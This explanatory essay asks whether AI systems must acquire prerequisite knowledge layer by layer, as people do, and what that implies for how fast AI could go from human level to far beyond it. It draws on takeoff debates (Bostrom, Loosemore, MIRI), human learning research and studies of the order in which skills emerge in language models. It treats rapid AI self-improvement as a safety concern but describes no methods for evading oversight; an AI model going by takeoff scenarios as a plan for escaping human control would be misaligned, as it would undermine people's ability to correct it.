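# Must a machine learn in layers? Prerequisite knowledge, expert mastery and fast AI takeoff

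## What is the argument that a machine must learn in layers?

Almost nobody starts with quantum mechanics, the branch of physics that describes atoms and the particles inside them. A student first learns arithmetic, then algebra, then calculus and the algebra of vectors and matrices. Alongside the mathematics, the student learns Newton's mechanics, whose concepts of energy and momentum reappear in quantum theory in altered form. Most people take about fifteen years to get from their first sums to a first university course in quantum mechanics, and becoming a research physicist takes several more.

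Knowledge of this sort comes in layers. A layer is a body of knowledge that rests on earlier bodies and supports later ones, as calculus rests on algebra and supports mechanics. A prerequisite is any knowledge or skill without which a learner cannot pick up the next thing, or can do so only with much more effort. Some writers on artificial intelligence have concluded that a machine must also learn layer by layer, at roughly the pace people do. They think no AI system will go straight from ignorance to expert-level mastery, which means doing a field's real work as well as its trained specialists do, a higher bar than passing its exams. They also think AI will not go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, which people in the field call a fast takeoff.

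Whether they are right matters for AI safety. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), explains that when AI improves slowly, developers who find a dangerous flaw in one system can fix it in the next. In a fast takeoff, their safety measures may have to work on the first attempt.

### Four claims in one

The argument usually arrives in one piece, but it contains three premises and a conclusion:

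1. A learner can acquire advanced knowledge only after acquiring its prerequisites.
2. Each layer takes substantial time, for machines as for people.
3. Each new machine must pay that time again.
4. Therefore no machine goes from ignorance to mastery, or from human level to far beyond it, in a short time.

The need to learn layers in a fixed order does not determine how long learning them takes. Suppose a subject has ten layers, each of which really does have to wait for the one below. The total learning time is then the sum of ten times, t₁ + t₂ + … + t₁₀, and hiring ten tutors to teach all the layers at once will not shorten it. But a student who needs a year for each layer finishes in ten years, while a machine that needs a day for each finishes in ten days without skipping any.

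Even if machines must learn prerequisites, and learn them slowly, later machines may not have to repeat the process. Suppose a machine takes the full ten years, as the student does. If its owners can then copy what it has learned into a second machine, the second one has the whole subject from the start. Five successive generations of machines would need fifty years of schooling if each had to begin from nothing, but only ten years, plus the time for any new material, if each could begin where the last one stopped.

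The conclusion also conflates getting from ignorance to mastery with getting from human level to far beyond it. A machine can reach mastery mostly by learning layers that people have already written down, but going far beyond human level requires, at least in part, frontier knowledge that nobody has discovered yet. Discovery can take much longer than study. Max Planck made the first quantum hypothesis in 1900, and Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger gave quantum mechanics its modern form in 1925 and 1926, so physicists needed a quarter of a century to find what a student now covers in a year or so. A machine that reads quickly has an obvious advantage over the student, but a much less obvious one over Heisenberg, who depended on what laboratories had managed to measure.

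Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, separates reaching human-level ability from going beyond it. The explosion begins only when a sufficiently qualified machine "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities). Everything the machine learns before then is part of the build-up. A machine could take thirty years to reach human level and a week to go far past it, so we can't predict the length of the second stage from the first. Loosemore expects the second stage to involve discovery, and suggests that AI scientists who think a thousand times faster than people might go from high-school physics to inventing relativity in a day. A day at that speed is equivalent to a little under three years of human thought, which makes the scenario less far-fetched than it sounds,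 but it also assumes that thinking is what takes the time.

Written knowledge may matter less to takeoff than either side supposes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), suggested that a machine of human-level intelligence might become much more capable by quickly reading the whole internet. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of his chapter on speed, one participant asked why such a machine would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. If the machine has already learned the written layers of knowledge by then, reading can neither cause a sudden jump in its capability nor delay takeoff.

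*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 essay against fast takeoff, argues that how long one AI takes to absorb a body of data matters less than how long its makers take to produce the next, more capable version. That delay would slow takeoff even if every machine learned instantly, so refuting the argument from layers would not establish that takeoff will be fast. The futurist Anders Sandberg's list of seven possible brakes, which Loosemore set out to answer, includes investment, hardware, the complexity of software and the slow gathering of evidence by experiment, but not the time needed to teach a machine.

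### Turing's child machine

The comparison with schooling is about as old as the field. Turing (1950) proposed testing a machine by whether it can pass for a person in a typed conversation, and asked how anyone could write a program good enough to pass. He doubted that the program would need more than about a billion binary digits, but he wrote only about a thousand a day, and at that rate sixty people would have to work steadily for fifty years. He suggested programming a child's mind instead, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and would therefore be easy to program. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

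Turing made the earliest well-known version of the claim that machines need as much schooling as people. He offered no evidence for it and wanted only a rough figure for planning. He also wrote that the parts of a 1950 computer that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, which counts against the claim. He treated this speed as a margin of safety to cover losses of speed elsewhere, and did not ask whether it might shorten the schooling.

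His plan also involves repeating the teaching. The experimenter teaches one child machine, sees how well it learns, then tries another and compares. The plan never has the second machine inherit the first one's lessons.

### How a language model gets its knowledge

Training today looks little like Turing's schoolroom. A language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, is a neural network, which is a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. When training begins, the weights are random and the model produces gibberish.

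Pretraining, the long first stage, teaches the network to predict text. Developers feed it passages from an enormous collection of books, web pages, papers and computer code. At every point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the word or fragment that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The program calculates which direction each weight should move to reduce the penalty, and shifts each one very slightly that way. It repeats this over trillions of fragments.

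Developers don't give the network the rules of grammar or algebra. It learns whatever it does of them because they help it predict text. Developers also tend to shuffle the collection, so unlike in a school curriculum, a page on quantum field theory may come before a page on fractions.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model produces whole answers, or series of actions such as writing and running a program, and a grader scores the result. The grader may be a person, a model that has learned people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether the program passes its tests. Training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike pretraining, which imitates what people have written, reinforcement learning can reward an answer that no person ever wrote. This difference will matter for knowledge that nobody has yet.

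What the model has learned is stored in its weights, which are a list of numbers. A model with a hundred billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop's disk. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, and every copy has the same knowledge as the original. A physicist's knowledge is stored in connections between brain cells, and no instrument can copy those connections into another person's brain, so every student has to start with basic arithmetic.

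But a set of weights works only in a network of the design that produced it. When developers change the design substantially, they usually start from random weights and train again. The claim that each new machine must learn from scratch is therefore partly right, since it applies to new designs, though not to new copies.

### How fast is fast?

Writers use "fast" for different lengths of time. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom called the passage from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. CeSIA uses "fast" to mean perhaps days or even hours, and "slow" to mean months or years. A two-year takeoff is therefore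 moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by the other two.

In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within days, weeks or a few months. A few months is a useful limit for the question of layers because a person can hardly finish one university course in that time. A machine that learned at a human pace could not make the transition that quickly if it had much to learn along the way.

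Even the "slow" scenarios are fast by ordinary standards. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year stretch before it first doubles within a single year, as quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades. In Tom Davidson's forecast, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI takes about three years to go from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and clearly superhuman systems follow within another year. If every new machine needed a human-length education, Davidson's timetable would be wrong, and so would Bostrom's. At full strength, the argument from layers rules out far more than fast takeoff, which is some reason to suspect one of its premises.

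The speed of a takeoff is also separate from its continuity. CeSIA calls progress "continuous" if it follows a smooth and predictable trend, and notes that even a very fast takeoff could be continuous. A strict order of prerequisites bears more directly on continuity than on speed, because it requires a machine to pass through the intermediate steps but does not determine how long each one takes.

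### Who disputes what

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski included an "argument from childhood" in *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk on his site Idle Words. He observed that fast takeoff requires a machine to redesign itself without relearning everything on a human timescale. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* estimated that a person's raw intelligence takes sixteen years to mature and that becoming a head hardware architect takes twenty more, so a newly designed AI would not be fully capable instantly. A writer at the blog Wyclif's Dust argued in October 2025 that AI will probably master fields of expertise one by one, since even a very clever person who changes jobs has to learn the new one.

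In *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous computer scientist argues that a machine can't skip prerequisites and that training must be slow, but also points out that engineers need to design an AI only once and can then save and copy it. This matches the position in the ten-layer example, where learning has prerequisites and is slow but doesn't have to be repeated.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, expects machines to move faster. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) argues that one machine's new skill can easily spread to all the others, and that "fully-trained forks" can start work as soon as there is hardware to run them. Byrnes thinks language models are the wrong kind of system for this, but he expects a future kind that could master an unfamiliar field and all its prerequisites in about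 a day. He means a capacity to learn, which a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute separates from competence already acquired. A machine could have a great capacity to learn and still have no competence in a field it had never encountered.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala found no theory of AI precise enough to settle how quickly a machine could gain expertise. He turned to research on how people become experts, and concluded that nobody can rule out the rapid development of superintelligence.

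## Why do people learn mathematics before quantum mechanics?

Scott Young, who writes about self-education, describes quantum mechanics as the top of a tall pyramid of earlier subjects. He thinks most ideas are about equally easy for anyone with the right background, and that quantum mechanics seems hard mainly because few people have it. But how much of that background a student needs depends on the problem.

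### Two quantum problems and what they require

Electrons and many atoms behave like tiny magnets because of a property called spin. When physicists send silver atoms through an uneven magnetic field, as Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach did in 1922, each atom swerves by a fixed amount in one of two opposite directions. Quantum mechanics gives the probability of each result.

A physicist describes the spin with a vector, here a pair of numbers. A particle that is certain to swerve up in a vertical field has the vector (1, 0), and one that is certain to swerve down has (0, 1). For a field along a horizontal direction x, the vectors for the two results are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. To find the probability of a result, the physicist multiplies the particle's vector by the vector for that result, entry by entry, adds the products and squares the size of the total. If a particle with the vector (1,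 0) enters a field along x, the total for the first result is 1 × 1/√2 + 0 × 1/√2 = 1/√2, and its square is 1/2, so the particle is equally likely to go either way.

So far a student needs only ordinary numbers. But there is a third direction, y, at right angles to the other two, and experiments show that a particle certain to go one way along y has even odds both vertically and along x. Even odds vertically require the vector's two entries to be equal in size. With ordinary numbers the only such vectors, apart from a change of overall sign, are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and those already describe certainty along x. Physicists therefore use i, the square root of −1, and describe the particle with the vector (1, i)/√2. For the first result along x, this vector gives a total of (1 + i)/2. The squared size of a complex number a + bi is a² + b², so the probability is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, as required.

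The measurement corresponds to a matrix, a square table of numbers that turns one vector into another. The matrix for x has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it swaps a vector's two entries. It leaves (1, 1) unchanged and multiplies (1, −1) by −1. Vectors that a matrix only rescales are its eigenvectors, and the scale factors are its eigenvalues. Here the eigenvalues are +1 and −1, which label the two possible results.

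The calculation requires only complex numbers, vectors, small matrices and probability. It uses no calculus and none of Newton's laws, although a student who hasn't studied angular momentum won't see why physicists count spin as a form of it. Anyone with a pocket calculator can also get the probability from the formula (1 + cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the direction in which the particle's spin is certain and the direction of the measurement. This formula is not enough when two particles are entangled, meaning that neither has a definite state of its own. So the prerequisites grow with what the student wants to do, and someone who can answer the standard exam question may lack most of what a working physicist relies on.

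The hydrogen atom, one electron bound to one proton, is a different matter. The usual way to find its possible energies E is to solve Schrödinger's equation:

−(ħ²/2m)∇²ψ − (e²/4πε₀r)ψ = Eψ

The wave function, ψ, assigns a complex number to every point in space, and its squared size gives the probability of finding the electron near that point. The first term represents the energy of motion and the second the electrical attraction at distance r, both adapted from classical physics. The symbol ∇² adds up second derivatives in three directions, and the remaining symbols are constants. Solving the equation takes several terms of calculus. Students rewrite it in terms of a distance and two angles, split it into three simpler differential equations, and discard solutions that grow without limit. For a bound electron, the remaining solutions exist only at energies of −13.6/n² electronvolts, where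 n is 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Yet Wolfgang Pauli found the same energies in early 1926, before Schrödinger published his equation. He used matrices, algebra and a quantity from classical mechanics that astronomers use to describe planetary orbits. Freericks and Doughty (2023), in *Should we trade off higher-level mathematics for abstraction to improve student understanding*, point out that teachers can treat all the solvable quantum problems with abstract methods like Pauli's, which often work better with students than differential equations do. A student who uses these methods can therefore find the energies without first learning differential equations.

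| Knowledge | Predicting a spin measurement | Finding hydrogen's energies |
|---|---|---|
| Complex numbers | Yes | Only in some methods |
| Vectors and matrices | Yes | In Pauli's method |
| Probability | Yes | Only to say where the electron is |
| Calculus and differential equations | No | In Schrödinger's method |
| Classical mechanics and electricity | Only for the physical meaning | Yes, for the energy formula |
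| Earlier models of the atom | No | No |

Some teachers have rearranged their courses to be "spin-first", starting with the Stern–Gerlach experiment and matrices and introducing Schrödinger's equation later. "Position-first" courses start with wave functions and differential equations. Buzzell, Barthelemy and Atherton (2024), in *Quantum mechanics curriculum in the US*, examined quantum mechanics courses at 99 research universities and found that 26.3% were spin-first and 73.7% position-first. Of 112 introductory "modern physics" courses, where most students first meet quantum ideas, none was spin-first. The most common prerequisite for those introductory courses is a second calculus course, which the spin calculation doesn't use. Many of the students have not yet taken the matrix algebra that it does use.

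Sadaghiani tried the spin-first order with second-year students at Cal Poly Pomona, a public university in California, and compared them with students the same instructor taught position-first. According to Buzzell and colleagues, the spin-first students averaged 63% on a test of basic concepts, compared with 57% and 55% for position-first students. The comparison is too small to establish which order is better, but it suggests that students can begin with spin without learning less.

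### Logic, memory and the timetable

People learn mathematics before quantum mechanics for at least three reasons. Quantum mechanics logically depends on mathematics, human memory is limited, and schools and universities organise their teaching in that order. These reasons have very different consequences for a machine.

Logical dependence is the most likely to carry over to machines. Nobody can multiply matrices without multiplying numbers, and a machine that computes a spin probability with matrices has to perform the same multiplications in some form. But when several methods reach the same result, as with hydrogen, a learner needs the prerequisites for only one of them. Those prerequisites also don't have to be learned years earlier. A student can learn what a matrix is and what a spin measurement is in the same week.

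Human memory adds a constraint that has little to do with physics. Most people can hold only about four unrelated items in working memory at once, but they get round this limit by grouping familiar material into chunks. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds. A master put about sixteen pieces back correctly and a beginner about four, but when the pieces were placed at random, the master did about as badly as the beginner. The master remembered familiar groups of pieces, each taking up one place in memory. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) lists chunking among at least five ways earlier knowledge can help later learning.

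The concept of an eigenvector is a chunk of this kind. To a physicist it is one idea, but a newcomer has to keep in mind a matrix, a vector, the rule for multiplying them and rescaling all at once, which leaves no room to think about the physics. This is why practising the mathematics beforehand helps so much, even when a teacher could explain everything on the spot.

A language model can hold the text of several books in its input, so it doesn't need chunking to save space. But the network performs a fixed amount of calculation for each fragment of text it produces, so doing a familiar operation in fewer steps leaves more calculation for the rest of the problem. Something like chunking may therefore help machines too, but it wouldn't necessarily require them to learn subjects in the same order as people.

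The timetable is the reason least likely to apply to a machine. Schools move children of the same age through the same material a few hours a week, and universities fit courses into terms. Buzzell and colleagues found that 56 US physics departments required an average of 63.5 classroom hours on quantum topics, with a range from 12 to nearly 122. With the customary two or three hours of private study per hour of class, the average total is roughly 190 to 250 hours, or five or six working weeks. Students spend most of the fifteen years before that on other subjects, on growing up, and on layers of knowledge that quantum mechanics may or may not require. Research training adds more years, and in many fields it has been getting longer.

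Some layers also persist out of habit, even though they may do harm. Many modern physics courses teach Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus like planets. Buzzell and colleagues describe a survey of thirteen quantum mechanics instructors, one of whom called the model "hideous" and wished that teachers didn't have to "unteach it later". Two thirds of the instructors agreed.

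### Does the order have to be that way?

The psychologist Robert Gagné proposed in the early 1960s that a person who has failed to learn any of the topics beneath a given topic will be unable to learn that topic. He and his colleagues broke tasks such as solving linear equations into a hierarchy of smaller skills, taught them with printed programmes, and tested each learner on every skill. Phillips, in *The Development of Optimal Instructional Sequences*, explains how they scored the results. For any two neighbouring skills, only one result contradicts the theory: a learner who passes the higher skill but fails the lower one. Gagné therefore calculated

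(passed both + failed both) / (passed both + failed both + passed only the higher)

and accepted the hierarchy if the ratio was at least 0.90. The early studies mostly met this standard. *Past and future research on learning hierarchies* (1974) proposed that research into whether hierarchies were valid should be considered "virtually at an end".

Phillips and Kane (1974), in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, showed that the ratio was not enough to validate a hierarchy. They gave 111 children aged about eight to twelve a test of whole-number addition, with the skills in Gagné's logical order, and a second test with the same items in random order. Both orders passed the ratio test, except for a couple of pairs of items. Suppose 95% of children can do each of two unrelated sums. About 90.25% will pass both, 0.25% will fail both, and 4.75% will pass only the one labelled "higher", which gives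 a ratio of 0.95. Swapping the labels gives 0.95 again. When children have already learned most of the material at school, their test results are weak evidence of what they had to learn first.

Better statistics didn't produce a single ordering either. *Analyzing Learning Hierarchies Relative to Transfer Relationships Within Arithmetic* (Kane, 1971) applied seven methods of analysis to children's results on 11 steps in adding fractions and obtained seven different orderings.

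A more direct test is to teach the same material in different orders. Phillips cites four studies in which learners who followed a hierarchy finished sooner, made fewer errors and solved complex problems better than learners who got the material in scrambled order. Several other studies found that order made little difference, though some of them had design flaws. A 1969 summary of research on mathematical tasks concluded that people can master the individual skills even in random order, but that a logical order is the most efficient overall. This conclusion is much weaker than Gagné's claim, since it implies that most prerequisites save effort and relatively few are essential.

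Justin Skycak argues in *The Importance of Learning Your Prerequisites* that learning has to run from the bottom up. He thinks someone who starts with the training of neural networks and looks up each unfamiliar symbol will end up with only a patchy outline of a calculus course, and that most people will give up. But he allows that a few exceptionally persistent learners would get through, more slowly and with more gaps.

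Knowledge space theory, which the mathematicians Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in 1985, describes partial order more exactly. It represents a subject as a set of problems, and a person's knowledge state as the subset that the person can solve. Only some subsets are feasible. In its basic form, the theory requires that the empty set and the full set are feasible, and that the union of any two feasible states is also feasible.

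A simplified example has four skills: algebra (A), matrices (M), differential equations (D) and hydrogen's energies (H). M and D each require A, and H requires A and at least one of M and D. Of the 16 possible subsets of these skills, 8 are feasible: nothing, A, AM, AD, AMD, AMH, ADH and AMDH. A learner can acquire the four skills one at a time in 24 different orders, but only 4 of those pass solely through feasible subsets. Everyone must learn A before H, but they can take different routes between the two. If one person learns H through matrices and another through differential equations, algebra may be the only other skill they share.

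Finding out which states are feasible for an actual subject is much harder. If every school teaches fractions before decimals, researchers will rarely meet a child who knows decimals but not fractions, even if children could learn decimals first. As a rigorous test, the psychologist Richard White proposed teaching the skills to different groups, with one group for each possible order. Five skills would need 120 groups, and Kane's 11 steps would need 39,916,800. White accepted that researchers would usually have to settle for less. Experimenters who work with neural networks can get much closer to his design, because they can reset a network and retrain it in another order as often as they can pay for the computing.

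### How much does preparation speed up learning?

If each layer made the next one faster to learn, a missing layer would slow everything above it. The largest studies of students support this idea less than one might expect.

In 2023 Kenneth Koedinger and three colleagues analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 learners, in 27 sets of data from tutoring software, online courses and educational games. Their statistical model treats a learner's performance on each skill as a straight line:

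ln(p / (1 − p)) = starting knowledge + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

where p is the probability of a correct first answer. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, summarise the results. A typical student began a skill at about 65% correct and needed about seven practice attempts to reach 80%. Students differed a great deal in where they started. One at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts, and one at the 75th percentile about 4. But at the same two percentiles of learning rate, they needed about 8 and 7. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, found much the same in data from over 15,000 students.

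Students' learning rates probably differ more than those figures suggest. Lee and colleagues refitted the model using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets where they could do this, the estimated spread in starting knowledge barely changed, but the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%. Learning tends to be fastest at the beginning, and struggling students often practise for longer, so a straight line fitted to all the attempts can hide differences between students. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, adds that the method ignores whatever students learn from the lesson before they start practising. A quick student may have learned most of the skill by then. Even if the gap in learning rates is two or three times as large as first reported, it is still smaller than the gap in starting points.

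*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (Koedinger, Blaser and colleagues, 2025) tested whether students with weaker mathematics learn chemistry more slowly. It followed 183 students in introductory chemistry at American community colleges, and another 279 the next semester. Three chemistry teachers rated how much mathematics each skill involved, from 0 to 3. In the first group, a typical student started at 76% correct on skills with no mathematics and 36% on those with the most, so the mathematics made the work harder. But students learned the mathematical skills at least as quickly as the others. Students with weaker mathematics also learned chemistry at the same rate as the rest. The correlation between mathematical preparation and learning rate was −0.03 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero.

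The study doesn't show that a student with no algebra could have kept up. Everyone in it had enough schooling to enrol in a college chemistry course, and the software gave hints and immediate feedback, including help with the mathematics when a student needed it. Many kinds of expert work offer no such feedback. But the study suggests that a teacher can supply missing pieces of a prerequisite along the way, and that less prepared students mainly have more to learn.

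Simonsmeier and colleagues found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of 493 studies with over 126,000 participants. What people knew before learning correlated strongly with what they knew afterwards (0.53), but had almost no correlation with how much they gained (−0.06). Gain here means the share of the possible improvement, so going from 80% to 90% counts the same as going from 0% to 50%. Both findings can hold because if everybody gains about the same amount, those who started ahead finish ahead.

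The average correlation is near zero, but there are large effects in both directions. The researchers expect the correlation with gains in a new study to fall anywhere between −0.69 and 0.62. Earlier knowledge can hinder learning, as when children apply what they know about whole numbers to fractions. It can also help. In nine randomised trials, experimenters taught some learners relevant material beforehand, and those learners knew more at the end, with an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.39. But the trials measured only final knowledge, so some of the advantage may be what the learners were taught beforehand.

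The kind of earlier knowledge probably matters more than the amount. Carl Hendrick describes an experiment in which Zachary Buchin and Neil Mulligan spent three days teaching people three topics from one field, such as sensation and perception, and then had them study a new topic from it. According to *The prior knowledge paradox*, a commentary on research of this kind, the training made the new topic feel easier, but people learned it no better than topics from a field they had not studied. Neighbouring topics in psychology mostly don't depend on each other the way eigenvectors depend on matrices. Whether a learner is ready for the next step can depend on knowing one particular thing, however much or little else they know about the field.

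None of these studies measured how fast a machine would learn. If people do learn at similar rates, the most likely explanation is that they have similar brains. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* is consistent with this. In four experiments, people differed consistently in working memory, but nobody was consistently better than anyone else at picking up a sequence of movements through practice. The figure of seven attempts per skill comes from people using teaching software. A neural network learns differently, and may need thousands of examples where a student needs seven, but it can get through thousands in the time a student takes to read one.

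## In what order do machines acquire skills, and is it the human order?

Richard White's ideal experiment on the order of learning needed a new group of pupils for every possible sequence, because pupils who have learned skills in one order can't start over and learn them in another. Training a neural network leaves a better record, because developers save copies of its weights at intervals, called checkpoints. Researchers can later give every checkpoint the same test to find out when a skill appeared. Several groups have done this with language models, and others with programs that play Go and chess. The machines usually learn easy things before hard ones, but some things that are easy for people are hard for machines.

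### Ten models, 91 small tasks

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which holds that skills appear in a stable order during pretraining, with simple skills before the skills that combine them, even though nobody sorts the training text. They assembled 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string of random letters, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital and translating "hello" into French. Another 38 composite tasks combine simpler ones, such as translating "hola" into English and writing the result backwards ("olleh").

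The researchers gave these tests to about twenty checkpoints from each of ten models. The models came from four families, had between 410 million and 13 billion weights, and were trained on different collections of text, one of them heavy on computer code. A skill's emergence point is the point in training when a model first passes a set accuracy, here 80%. Ranking the tasks by emergence point gives an order for each model, and a rank correlation measures how well two orders match, from 1 for identical orders to 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.81 across all 45 pairs of models and never fell below 0.64. Copying came first, changing the case of letters came fairly early, translation came later, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last skills to appear.

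Composite skills mostly emerged after their components, with many exceptions. In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite emerged no earlier than its two components. In 19 cases it came before one of them, and in 3 it came before both. If the three skills emerged in random order, the composite would come last only a third of the time.

Some exceptions may come from the tests themselves. All three cases in which the composite skill came before both of its components involved picking out a first letter. The sample item for that skill alone is a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", while the composite tasks start from single words, so the component test may have been harder than the composite one.

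Several of the tests are also very short. The three basic logic tests have twelve items each, with answers such as "true". A model that guesses between true and false has about a 2% chance of passing one by getting at least ten right. If its guesses are independent, its chance of passing at least once across twenty checkpoints is about one in three. Such luck doesn't seem to explain the main result, because the average correlation was still 0.79 when Liu and colleagues required a model to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row.

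The agreement weakens when emergence is defined as the point where a model first reaches 80% of its own best score on a task, which the researchers also recorded. The average correlation then drops to 0.50, and for one pair of models it is only 0.08. They suggest that weak models cause the drop. A model that never gets more than 10% of a task's items right passes this relative threshold at 8%, perhaps very early, without ever being able to do the task. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because a model passes it only once it can do the task.

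But using a fixed threshold also produces some of this agreement. Any model is likely to take longer to reach 80% on a hard task than on an easy one, and the researchers put all the tasks a model never mastered together at the end of its order. The 0.81 therefore shows mainly that the same tasks are hard for all ten models, and doesn't show that a model learns the hard tasks by building on the easy ones.

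Another part of the study deals more directly with how skills combine. For each task, the researchers averaged the network's internal activity just before it gave a correct answer and recorded the result as a long list of numbers. Tasks with similar lists had similar learning curves, so the researchers could use the lists to predict the curve of a composite task they had held back. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error grew by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Composite tasks seem to have something in common that their components lack. A model that can translate and capitalise may still have to learn to do one after the other.

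All of these tasks are far simpler than expert work. Capitalising a French word adds a second step but no new concept, whereas a physics student meets new concepts at nearly every layer, and there are many more than two layers. The study is good evidence that pretraining has a repeatable order for tasks involving spelling, word forms and short sums. These tasks can't show whether quantum mechanics follows mechanics in the same way.

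### School mathematics without a school

Mathematics offers a closer comparison with people, because school curricula set out the order in which students learn it. In *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) took 44 skills from the Common Core, the curriculum that 41 American states use, from kindergarten to eighth grade (roughly ages five to fourteen). For each skill they wrote a formal grammar that generates problems, and had a language model turn these into word problems. To catch bad translations, they had the model turn each word problem back into symbols and kept only those whose answer stayed the same. They then ran the problems on checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 12 billion weights.

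In a 2025 version of the study, Mishra, Poesia and Noah Goodman reported that skills emerged in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, even though the training data were in random order. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) describes the same pattern in checkpoints of its open Olmo models, which learned simple arithmetic before algebra. Since no teacher arranged this order, it must come from the mathematics, the network or how often each kind of problem appears in the text.

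The correlation is far from perfect, and the scores of finished models show where it fails. These are the average scores of the models in the 2024 study:

| School grade | K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 87% | 91% | 89% | 87% | 70% | 59% | 78% | 57% | 38% |

From first grade on, the models' accuracy fell as the grade rose, except that they did much better on sixth-grade problems than on fourth- and fifth-grade ones. Part of the reason is that grade labels describe how children progress. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) point out in *LittleLearner* that some sixth-grade skills involve doing arithmetic fluently or by a standard method, which a test can't detect if it checks only the final answer. They also found that a set of sixth-grade problems meant to cover equations really tested third-grade subtraction, such as working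 out how many grapes a farmer has left after selling 78 of 414.

Li and colleagues removed these problems before testing a model of their own, but its skills still didn't follow the school order. They trained a network with 5 billion weights on 88 billion fragments of web text, after filtering out as much material taught above fifth grade as possible. The model did well on small multiplications and divisions, worse on dividing a long number by a single digit, and better on dividing by a two-digit number. Schools teach single-digit divisors first because the two-digit method builds on them. A comparison model trained on unfiltered text didn't follow the school order either.

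One possible explanation is the length of the answer. For a pupil doing long division, 9,216 ÷ 32 is harder than 9,216 ÷ 4, because it requires working out how many times 32 goes into 92. But the first answer is 288 and the second is 2,304, so a network that produces answers one digit at a time has one fewer digit to get right with the first problem. The scores show that the model could be better at the advanced skill than at the one supposed to support it, but they come from the end of training, so they don't show when it learned each skill.

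### Useful skills first

If a network trained on shuffled text learns arithmetic before algebra, this may be because algebra depends on arithmetic or because arithmetic appears more often in the text.

Eric Michaud and three colleagues developed the second idea in 2023, in a theory of why larger models predict text better. They proposed that a network's knowledge comes in discrete units, which they call quanta. In their theory, a network either has a unit or lacks it, and having it lowers the network's prediction error on text that requires it. The network first learns the units that lower its average error most.

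In the simplest version, the penalty on a fragment is *b* if the network lacks the unit that the fragment needs, and a smaller number *a* if it has the unit. Let *p*ₖ be the share of fragments that need the *k*th most common unit. A network that has learned the first *n* units then has an average penalty of

*a* + (*b* − *a*) × (*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …)

Michaud and his colleagues assumed that *p*ₖ falls in proportion to 1/*k*^(1+α). The sum in brackets then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*^α. If α is 0.5, learning ten times as many units cuts the avoidable part of the penalty by a factor of about three. This would explain why the average penalty falls smoothly as models grow, even if each unit is learned suddenly, because thousands of small jumps at different times add up to a smooth curve.

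In one experiment, neural networks learned an artificial problem made up of hundreds of separate puzzles. For each puzzle, the network had to determine whether a few particular binary digits included an odd number of ones, and some puzzles appeared much more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle rather abruptly, and generally learned the common ones before the rare ones. Learning one puzzle doesn't help with any other, so the order can't have come from some puzzles depending on others. A stable sequence of skills is therefore weak evidence that the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

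The two explanations are hard to separate in real text because they usually predict the same order. Every page that works out an eigenvalue involves multiplication, but very few pages that involve multiplication also involve eigenvalues. If a learner needs one skill every time it uses another, the supporting skill must be at least as common, so an order based on usefulness will mostly look like an order based on dependence. Liu and colleagues note that Michaud's theory treats the units as independent and leaves open how they build on one another.

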